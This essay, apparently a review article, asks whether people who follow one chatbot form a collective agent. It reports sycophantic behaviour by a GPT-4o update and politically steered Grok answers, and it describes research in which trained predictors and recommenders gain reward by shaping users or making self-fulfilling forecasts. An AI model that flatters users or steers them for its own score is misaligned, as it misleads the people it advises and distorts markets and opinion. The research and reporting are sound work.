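*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in one causal model but not in another that is essentially the same. It proposes measuring goal-directedness as a matter of degree, by how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. By that measure, the goal of supporting the fund would predict little of what the savers' chatbot does today, but it could predict more if the company began to reward answers that supported the price.

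### One mediator and two roads

In game theory, many people can coordinate through one adviser without forming a group agent. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, laid the basis for correlated equilibrium. As *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) describes it, a mediator randomly draws a plan that assigns an action to every player, then privately recommends to each player her own action. This is an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from her recommendation while everyone else follows theirs.

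Suppose that 1,000 drivers can take either of two identical roads, A and B. A trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on the road. The table shows what happens under three ways of advising them:

| Advice | Average trip (minutes) | Driver told to take A who obeys | Same driver if she alone switches to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes A | 30 | 30 | 10.02 |
| 600 take A, 400 take B | 20.4 | 22 | 18.02 |
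| 500 take A, 500 take B | 20 | 20 | 20.02 |

Sending every driver to the same road gives the worst result if they all comply, and each driver has a strong reason to ignore the advice. Sending 600 drivers to A and 400 to B also fails, because anyone sent to A would rather be on B. With an even split, nobody gains by switching. The mediator can pick the 500 drivers for each road at random and tell each driver only her own road, and each driver does best by following the advice.

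Here the mediator has great influence without making people act alike. It determines which road every driver takes, yet the number on road A is always exactly 500. If the drivers tossed coins instead, that number would typically differ from 500 by about 16. Someone who measured the mediator's influence by how similarly people behaved would find less similarity than among independent drivers and might conclude that it had no influence. Coin tosses would give an average trip of 20.01 minutes, so the mediator barely improves on independent choice, but both give much shorter trips than identical advice.

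The drivers don't become a group agent by following the mediator, since each wants only a short trip. The mediator need not be an agent either. A box of 500 cards marked A and 500 marked B could be used to assign the drivers to roads just as well, even though it couldn't adjust if a landslide closed road B.

A chatbot that talks to one driver at a time could come close to this with a single policy, by randomly recommending each road half of the time. Similarly, the hiring vendor could give each firm a separate ranking that was as accurate as the algorithm but had unrelated errors. The weak candidate would then get a job about 39 percent of the time, down from 54. That may be hard in practice, because rankings from similar models tend to contain similar errors.

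### Does purpose matter to the people harmed?

A common reply is that whether correlated behaviour counts as agency doesn't matter to the people it harms. An applicant whom every employer rejects needs an income just as badly whether the rejections came from a plot or from a shared quirk in a screening program. The reply is right about the size of the harm and the need to prevent it. We can check how often the same people fail everywhere, or ask a vendor to vary its rankings, without first finding an agent. These checks matter more because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan warn, the effects of monoculture may be hard to notice without a shock to draw attention to them.

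But purpose matters in deciding who should answer for the harm. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody bore adequate legal responsibility. List argues that courts can close such gaps by holding the company itself responsible, because it is an agent. The savers and their chatbot do not form a comparable body that could be held responsible. The developer may still be at fault for how it designed the system, and a firm may be at fault for choosing to rely on it, but the case against either has to rest on what it did.

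List proposes that regulators require AI systems that act on their own in high-stakes settings either to be built to act as moral agents or to be covered by an arrangement that transfers liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring moral agency is too demanding and that the quality of AI systems can be checked in other ways. Both positions face a further difficulty with an AI system that only gives advice, because the user takes the final action.

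Purpose also affects which remedies will last, which matters to the people harmed. If a chatbot favours one of two candidates because of the text it was trained on, balancing its answers about them probably fixes the problem. But if its training rewarded winning votes for one candidate, balancing the answers may achieve little, because the next round could produce a model that gives her opponent's supporters less help with finding their polling station.

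## The case that the agency lies in the developer and its feedback loops

A deployed chatbot's policy does not change in response to what users do with its advice. On the view that the agency lies in the developer, the feedback loop runs through the company, which observes how people respond and updates the model. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

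### From one answer to the next version

Suppose the chatbot tells a saver to hold on to her falling fund. She keeps it, feels calmer and clicks the thumbs-up button. The company uses her rating and many others to train a new version, which is a little more likely to give the sort of answer that people rated highly. After the company releases it, the next savers who ask get slightly different advice, and they rate that too.

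OpenAI explained the middle of this loop in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses to prompts with a set of reward signals and adjusting the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI also gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and their "usage patterns". The company does not say whether those patterns include how many people come back. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024.

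A company can also change the answers within hours, without retraining the model, by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

The feedback loop misses many of the advice's effects. If a saver gives a thumbs-up on Monday to advice to buy a fund, and the fund collapses on Friday, her rating still counts in the answer's favour. The company learns how she felt about the answer, but much less about how it affected her savings, and probably nothing about how a million such answers affected the fund's price.

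### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by Friday it had reached everyone. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse.

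An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this. A frightened saver tells the model she wants to sell everything tonight. The primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the click signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20 percent of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The order switches once clicks make up more than a third of the reward, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

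Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company put the positive results ahead of the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI does not say in either of its two accounts how many people used the new version. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but the update was fully live for only three or four days, and some of those people would have used other models or not opened the app in that time. The number exposed was probably still very large.

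By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman wrote on April 29, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, that free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the figures look good.

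The withdrawal fits the view that the developer is steering. OpenAI compared the model's behaviour with a standard, found that it fell short, and corrected it for everyone within days, which no user could have done. The flattery fits this view less well, because the feedback loop had pushed the model's answers in a direction that OpenAI's own rules discourage.

Flattery also doesn't necessarily push a whole population in one direction. An agreeable chatbot encourages savers to do what they already want to do, whether that is selling or holding. These effects might largely cancel in a calm market, but when most savers were frightened, its encouragement would add to the selling.

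### How xAI changed Grok's political answers

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Early on May 14, 2025, somebody edited the system prompt it uses on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). South Africa's government says there is no evidence of such persecution. xAI said the unauthorised change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025). According to IT-Online, xAI also admitted that the edit had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them without review.

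xAI later changed Grok's politics deliberately. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, as The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. By July 6, xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions were responsible.

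Musk's control of Grok was far from complete. By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). In the same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. The Decoder links this to the instruction to be politically incorrect. xAI instead blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

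This loop could run much faster than OpenAI's, and it didn't need ratings from users. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that Grok's answer to the same question then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. Grok is therefore much better evidence than GPT-4o that an operator can choose the direction of a chatbot's advice. But the Times counted changed answers and did not test whether they changed readers' minds.

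### Training that rewards changing the users

A developer could also end up with a system that changes its users without anyone asking for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommendation program whose owner judges it by how well it predicts clicks. The program can score better by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own future inputs. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it warned of.

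Whether training exploits this possibility depends on the method. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round but raises its reward in the next round by a full point, whatever it does then. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that always defects averages −0.5, so cooperating earns more in the long run. But the learners were set up to count only the current round's reward, which should make them defect. A learner that cooperates anyway is giving up reward now for a higher reward in the next round, much as a recommender might sacrifice a few clicks to shape its audience.

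Learners with ordinary training almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation became common even though each learner still counted only the current round's reward. A learner that happened to cooperate tended to have better conditions, so it scored well and the program copied it. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also led to lasting cooperation in three of five runs, without copying.

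Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment mostly solved the problem, because the benefit of a learner's sacrifice went to the next learner to arrive. The rotation did not work well in a simulated news service, however, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues assumed in the simulation that recommendations change readers, so it shows only that the choice of training method can speed up the change.

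A chatbot developer does something similar to population-based training when it tests several versions on different groups of users and keeps the one with the best results. A version has little time to change its users if the developer measures results after a day, but after six months, a version that has made its users easier to please will have an advantage. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a sensible remedy for flattery, which may please people today and let them down later, but it could also favor versions that change what users want. The size of that risk depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Krueger and colleagues also tested only very simple learners, so their results may not apply to chatbots.

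### Predictions that help to make themselves true

An adviser rewarded only for accuracy can still have a reason to influence people. Its predictions can be self-fulfilling, coming true because people act on them, and it can then gain by making the world easier to predict. Abram Demski explored this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an informal 2019 story about oracle AI. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

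Suppose a model predicts the chance that a fund will fall next week. Its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fund falls and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning the model does best on average by reporting the true chance, as long as its forecast doesn't affect the fund.

Now suppose that savers read the forecast and that warnings make some of them sell. The fund has a 30 percent chance of falling if the forecast is 0, and every ten points on the forecast add five points to that chance:

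| Forecast | Actual chance of a fall | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the forecast of 60 percent is still correct after savers have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point and treat it as the honest answer. But the model gets its lowest average penalty, 0.20, by predicting a fall with certainty. That forecast is wrong one time in five and overstates the risk by 20 points. It scores better because it raises the chance of a fall to 80 percent, and an event with an 80 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 60 percent chance.

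The effect depends on how people react. Suppose instead that savers see a warning as an opportunity to buy, so that the chance of a fall is 90 percent when the forecast is zero and drops five points for every ten points the forecast rises. The honest forecast is again 60 percent, but the best-scoring one is now 57.5 percent, close to the honest one. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to fulfil or defeat itself.

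A rule that allowed only honest forecasts would not remove the incentive either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, for readers who use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would be correct once published: 10, 60 and 90 percent. Their average squared-error penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The AI therefore does equally well by making a run unlikely or very likely, though the two are very different for the bank's customers.

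Oesterheld and colleagues proved that better scoring rules can help only up to a point. If there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, some rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes. But it has to punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no such rule exists. Changing the way the model learns is more promising, and the following table combines their results with those of Krueger and colleagues:

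| How the developer trains the adviser | Does this reward influence over users? |
|---|---|
| On past outcomes or existing text | No, because its answers cannot change them |
| On new outcomes in repeated rounds, treating each round's outcomes as fixed | No, but its forecasts can still settle on a self-fulfilling value |
| On the score each forecast earns after people have reacted to it | Yes |
| By keeping the version that scores best after a period with its own users | It can, if changes in those users affect that version's score |

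Most of a language model's training belongs in the first row, because it consists of predicting text that people have already written. The clicks behind the GPT-4o update are harder to classify. They reward an answer for pleasing the reader, but readers click too soon to reward an answer for changing what they will like next month.

### Learning from beliefs that the model helped to form

Even if nothing in the training rewards influence, repeated retraining can reinforce whatever people already believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI adviser and many users who never talk to one another and all want to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user measures the number with some random error. The adviser combines all the users' estimates and sends the result to everyone, and each user combines it with her own measurements.

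The crucial assumption is that users and the adviser all treat old evidence as new. A user treats the adviser's estimate as an independent opinion, although it includes her own earlier estimate. The adviser likewise treats her estimate as independent, so both count the same measurements repeatedly and become overconfident.

Whether recycled confidence fades or grows depends on three quantities: the number of users, N − 1; the weight λ₁ that the adviser gives each user's stated confidence; and the weight λ₂ that each user gives the adviser's. Each round trip from the users to the adviser and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. Later evidence then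 counts for almost nothing, and the group settles on a wrong value.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, and with a million users, weights just above 0.001 are enough. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that large groups always lock in, since people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Their theorem also doesn't determine how far from the truth the group ends up, and a group that locked in on a nearly correct number would have lost little.

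Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the adviser and 100 users with opinions on four controversial topics from Reddit. On every topic, the users' opinions converged near one end of the scale. But they had told the simulated users how much to trust the adviser, and those users were the adviser's only source of beliefs. Real chatbots also learn from other sources, and real people check facts elsewhere.

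Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations on a website offering access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, this variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after such switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

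Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates. The study also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed or whether their beliefs were true. It therefore gives some reason to look for a feedback loop through training, but it does not show that one has locked anybody into a false belief.

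### Satisfaction, revenue and social outcomes

One objection is that, even with all of these loops, the developer isn't aiming at the collective effect. A company that sells subscriptions wants satisfied customers and revenue, and it probably has no preferred price for the saver's fund. The signals OpenAI says it uses, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, don't include a target for the stock market or an election.

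Kenton and colleagues' test supports this objection. If the savers' combined decisions began to push the fund's price down instead of up, but their ratings stayed the same, the company would have no reason to train the next version of the system differently. If savers instead began giving reassuring answers a thumbs-down, the next version would probably reassure them less. The company and its training process therefore adapt to the savers' approval, and the effect on the price is a by-product.

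The developer is still an agent, as firms generally are on List's account, and it steers the model. But it makes little sense to treat the developer, the model and the users as one larger agent pursuing a market outcome, because the developer takes no account of that outcome when it steers. In the company's feedback loop, users serve more as a source of feedback than as a means of producing an outcome. Their ratings feed into the next version of the model, but the company never sees most of what they later do with their money.

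Grok is closer to an exception, since Musk wanted its answers to lean a certain way. But the reports describe him reacting to the answers, not to their effect on voters. If xAI had tracked opinion polls and kept rewriting the prompt until the polls moved, Grok's users would have been the actuator in a closed loop, with xAI as the agent.

A developer can also learn about a by-product and decide to accept it. Since April 2025, OpenAI has known that clicks can favour flattery, so when it decides how much weight to give them, it is also deciding how much flattery to risk. A company might also discover that its reassuring answers were holding up the price of a fund, and keep them because users liked them. It would then be knowingly allowing the effect, even though it was not aiming at the price.

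## The case that users remain separate deciders

On the view that users remain separate deciders, people who consult the same chatbot usually still act for their own reasons. They ask about different things, get answers fitted to their circumstances, ignore many of them, and can open a rival chatbot if they don't like what they read. For example, a saver might keep a falling fund because she won't need the money for twenty years, and the chatbot's answer only reminded her of that. Her neighbour might read much the same answer and sell because he needs money to fix a leaking roof.

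This view holds only if people almost never follow the advice, or if the advice pushes them in different directions. Ignoring it often isn't enough, since the million traders who followed a chatbot only one time in ten still moved together.

### Different questions, similar answers

People ask chatbots for advice about many different things. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) sorts real requests for advice by how people phrase them. One user asked what business to start with 1,000 Canadian dollars, and another asked whether pacing around a room is bad for the joints. The answers to these two questions can't produce a collective effect, because no market or election depends on both. A collective effect needs many people asking about the same thing, such as a falling fund or a pair of candidates, and much of a chatbot's traffic probably isn't like that. A harder test of whether users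 remain separate deciders is how similar the answers are when the questions do overlap.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests with no single right answer, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each request 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers paired at random from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2.

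*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that this last comparison overstates how similar the answers are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a chatty tone even when they say different things. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, but pairs like this typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8. An effect therefore remains, since that is two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas.

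Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study collected no human answers, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people on creative tasks, found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

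Similarity of wording is a poor guide to decisions. An answer that tells the saver to hold and one that tells her to sell might score as very similar, since both discuss the same fund in the same tone. Kim and colleagues used more informative tests, in which a model has to choose an option. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree just because both are right. With 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

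Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. Two other results are harder to explain that way. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random, although some of that fifth may have been unsuited to the job.

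Most of the 2026 follow-up work supports the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of unknown quantities, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers verdicts on which of two answers is better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares models on 62 tasks, is the exception.

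| Source | Correlation between errors of different models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) | 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 (small models) | 0.91 between two answers from one model |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 (leading models from different companies) | 0.40 between Gemini models |
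| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.12 (Claude and Gemini) | 0.90 among a cluster of weaker models |

The human figure in the first row comes from older research on other questions, so the gap is only a rough indication. The last row supports the separate-deciders view, since Claude and Gemini were also the two best models in that comparison. But it correlates the sizes of the models' errors on each task, not their directions, and covers only 62 tasks. Overall, people who ask rival chatbots the same factual question seem likely to get the same mistakes. There is much less evidence about questions like the saver's, where the answer depends heavily on who is asking.

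### What personalisation changes

Personal details change the substance of a chatbot's financial advice, not only the wording. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave models descriptions of households and changed only the answer to a question about tolerance for risk. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Sending the identical description twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some of this variety is probably noise, since people may answer the same question about risk differently on another day, but noise also stops people from moving together.

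This supports the view that users decide separately. It suggests that much of the variation in advice could be personal. Kohli had to assume the size of that personal share, and changing one answer doesn't measure it.

Personal advice can still push people in the same direction. Suppose three savers have 20, 40 and 60 percent of their money in stocks, and a chatbot tells them to hold 30, 50 and 70 percent. Each gets a different figure, but all three buy stocks. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Compared with what survey respondents actually did, the models recommended that more people own stocks, that they hold a larger share of their wealth in them, and that they keep bigger savings buffers. Other models gave similar results. The advice may well be sound, since many households save too little, but that doesn't reduce its effect on the market.

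Personalisation also applies the same rules to many users. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models about giving up smoking while posing as different kinds of people. Every model named approved prescription drugs less often to apparent teenagers than to apparent adults, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points. There may be good medical reasons for this. But it still divides one large group of users who get similar advice into several smaller ones, and a teenager who tried all six models would find the same tendency in each.

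The best evidence that influence can stay individual comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), in which people discussed a dilemma with a language model and also wrote their own advice. Their advice resembled the messages from their own chat more closely than those another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma, but the participants' texts did not detectably converge. According to the study's title, the conversations also temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, so participants' values may have moved in a shared direction that the comparison of texts did not detect.

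None of these studies gave a model months of a user's past conversations, which a chatbot with memory can draw on. That history would probably make the advice even more individual, but it is still unknown how much more, or whether it would weaken any tendency to push users in the same direction.

### How many people follow the advice

The largest trial of advice-following so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, in July 2025 and had each of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to eight groups, which differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete advice, and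 included personal information about the participant. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of the participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent of participants said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. Among people with personal problems, the figure was 77.7 percent if the model had their personal information and 73.6 percent if it didn't. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for concrete advice made a reliable difference.

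Luettgau and colleagues also had an AI model rate the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. In both the advice groups and the hobby group, more than 60 percent of participants reported following advice with high or very high stakes. Participants were not detectably less willing to follow advice as the stakes rose, although most of the problems they brought were fairly minor.

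In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of people followed the AI's advice, but the trial doesn't show uptake, which is the share of people who acted differently because of the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with headaches to see a doctor, 75 of them go, and 70 would have gone anyway. A survey would find that 75 percent followed the advice, but uptake would be only 5 percent. To measure uptake, Luettgau and colleagues would have needed a comparison group with the same kinds of problem and no advice, and a record of what people in both groups then did.

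The hobby group doesn't fill that gap, because the chatbot gave its members advice too, roughly 0.4 pieces per exchange. Someone who mentioned baking sourdough, for example, might have received a recipe. In this group, 59.5 percent reported following advice, which suggests that people readily say they did. The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't measure uptake either, because it compares two kinds of advice on different subjects. The true effect of the personal advice could be smaller or larger.

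The answers were also self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The participants were paid volunteers who had one conversation for a study, after being told to treat the advice with caution. A worried person who seeks advice on their own might be more or less easily swayed.

The comparison between people with and without personalised advice is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned and both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate. The difference is small, and plausible values range from almost nothing to about eight points. If it is real, it complicates the separate-deciders view, because personalisation makes people more likely to follow advice even as it makes the advice more individual. Participants were also more likely to report following advice that had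 surprised them, which they were presumably less likely to have been planning already. Surprise was not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint, but together with the size of the reported figures it makes an uptake near zero hard to believe.

### Can users escape by switching?

People who distrust one chatbot can try another. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) prove that, in a simple model of competition between firms that accept or reject people, the option to switch leaves each firm with no performative power. Performative power is roughly how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

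In one model, two identical lenders accept everyone above a certain credit score. Applicants can raise their scores with some effort, for example by paying off a card early. A lender without a rival could set a high cutoff, and people would change their habits to reach it as long as the loan was worth the effort. With two lenders, everybody goes to the one with the lower cutoff, so each undercuts the other until both only break even. A lender who then raises its cutoff loses all its applicants to the other, and one who lowers it makes a loss, which the model rules out. Neither can change what applicants do, so each has a performative power of exactly zero. Similarly, in economics, two sellers of the same product can be enough to drive its price down to cost.

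The proof assumes that people compare the two services correctly and can switch without effort or expense. An applicant can compare two lenders' thresholds, but the saver can't tell from one answer that a chatbot tends to recommend holding, so she has no reason to leave. Hardt and colleagues also find that a firm has more power when it tailors decisions to individuals and less when people have good alternatives, so a user who would be nearly as happy asking her brother is hard to steer.

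Even where the result applies, it concerns what one firm can achieve by changing its algorithm while its rival changes nothing. Two chatbots might both lean towards advising savers to hold because they learned from the same texts. Neither company could change what savers do on its own, but savers would still hold more than if neither chatbot existed. Hardt and colleagues show that firms which collude can regain the power of a monopoly. Rival models that make similar errors could affect their users in much the same way without any agreement between the firms.

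Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make a more ambitious claim. They argue that rival models can serve a user well even if every one of them has the wrong aims, as long as their aims are wrong in different ways. One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical models that each favour a sponsor's drugs. With invented numbers for how much each party values two treatments, it works like this:

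| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 10 | 12 |
| Value to the model sponsored by A's maker | 15 | 12 |
| Value to the model sponsored by B's maker | 10 | 17 |
| Average of the two models | 12.5 | 14.5 |

The model sponsored by A's maker ranks A above B, although B is the better drug for the patient. But averaging the two models' scores cancels the sponsors' biases and puts B ahead by two points, which matches the patient's own scores. Collina and colleagues require that some weighted average of what the providers want comes close to what the user wants.

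They then suppose that the user tries every model and keeps the best, and that the providers compete for her while caring about what she ends up doing. In equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. If she were doing clearly worse, any provider could win her over by offering that adviser. Since her interests match a weighted average of the providers' interests, a change that made her much better off would also benefit at least one provider, which would already have made it.

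Now suppose both models favour drug A. Each assigns a value of 15 to A and 12 to B, so every weighted average of the two also puts A ahead, and competition between them cannot lead to the patient getting drug B. Collina and colleagues tested their condition by rewording one prompt in 100 ways, which produced 100 slightly wrong judges of moral scenarios and another 100 of films. Compared with the best single judge, the best weighted average reduced error by about half for the scenarios and by more than 70 percent for the films. But rewording a prompt makes the errors differ, and it is uncertain whether the errors of real rival models differ enough. The theory also assumes that the user can judge how well each model serves her.

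Competition should therefore work best against a slant that only one provider has. Users who dislike the political answers that Musk wanted from Grok can find others elsewhere. Competition works badly against mistakes that all providers share, and a second opinion doesn't help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user has no way of knowing which one to believe.

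Agreement between pairs of models can also understate the risk that many models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs would predict. Switching from one of these models to another would not have helped users on those questions.

### Discounting what the crowd does

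People who know that a crowd has consulted one chatbot can give less weight to what the crowd does. Suppose a woman sees five neighbours buy into a fund, each without knowing about the others. Before that, she thought the fund was equally likely to be good or bad. If each neighbour did independent research that is right 70 percent of the time, five purchases in a row are strong evidence. If all five followed one chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, they are worth no more than a single purchase. Her own research, also right 70 percent of the time, then tells her that the fund is bad:

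| What she assumes about the neighbours | Chance the fund is good, given their purchases | After her own research |
|---|---|---|
| All five did independent research | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| All five asked one chatbot | 70% | 50% |
| Either is equally likely | 74% | 55% |

If she believes the neighbours decided independently, she ignores her own findings and buys, but her research matters again if she suspects they relied on a common source. Five purchases in a row give her reason to suspect one, because five independent researchers would often have disagreed. If she initially put the chance of a common source at 50 percent, the purchases should raise it to about 85 percent.

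Economists study the wider consequences with models of herding, in which people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. After a convincing enough run of identical choices, the next person makes the same choice regardless of her own information. Later people then learn nothing from her choice, and they can all make the same mistake. If some people consult a shared AI and no one can see who did, those who take this into account give more weight to their own information than they otherwise would, which favours the view that users remain separate deciders.

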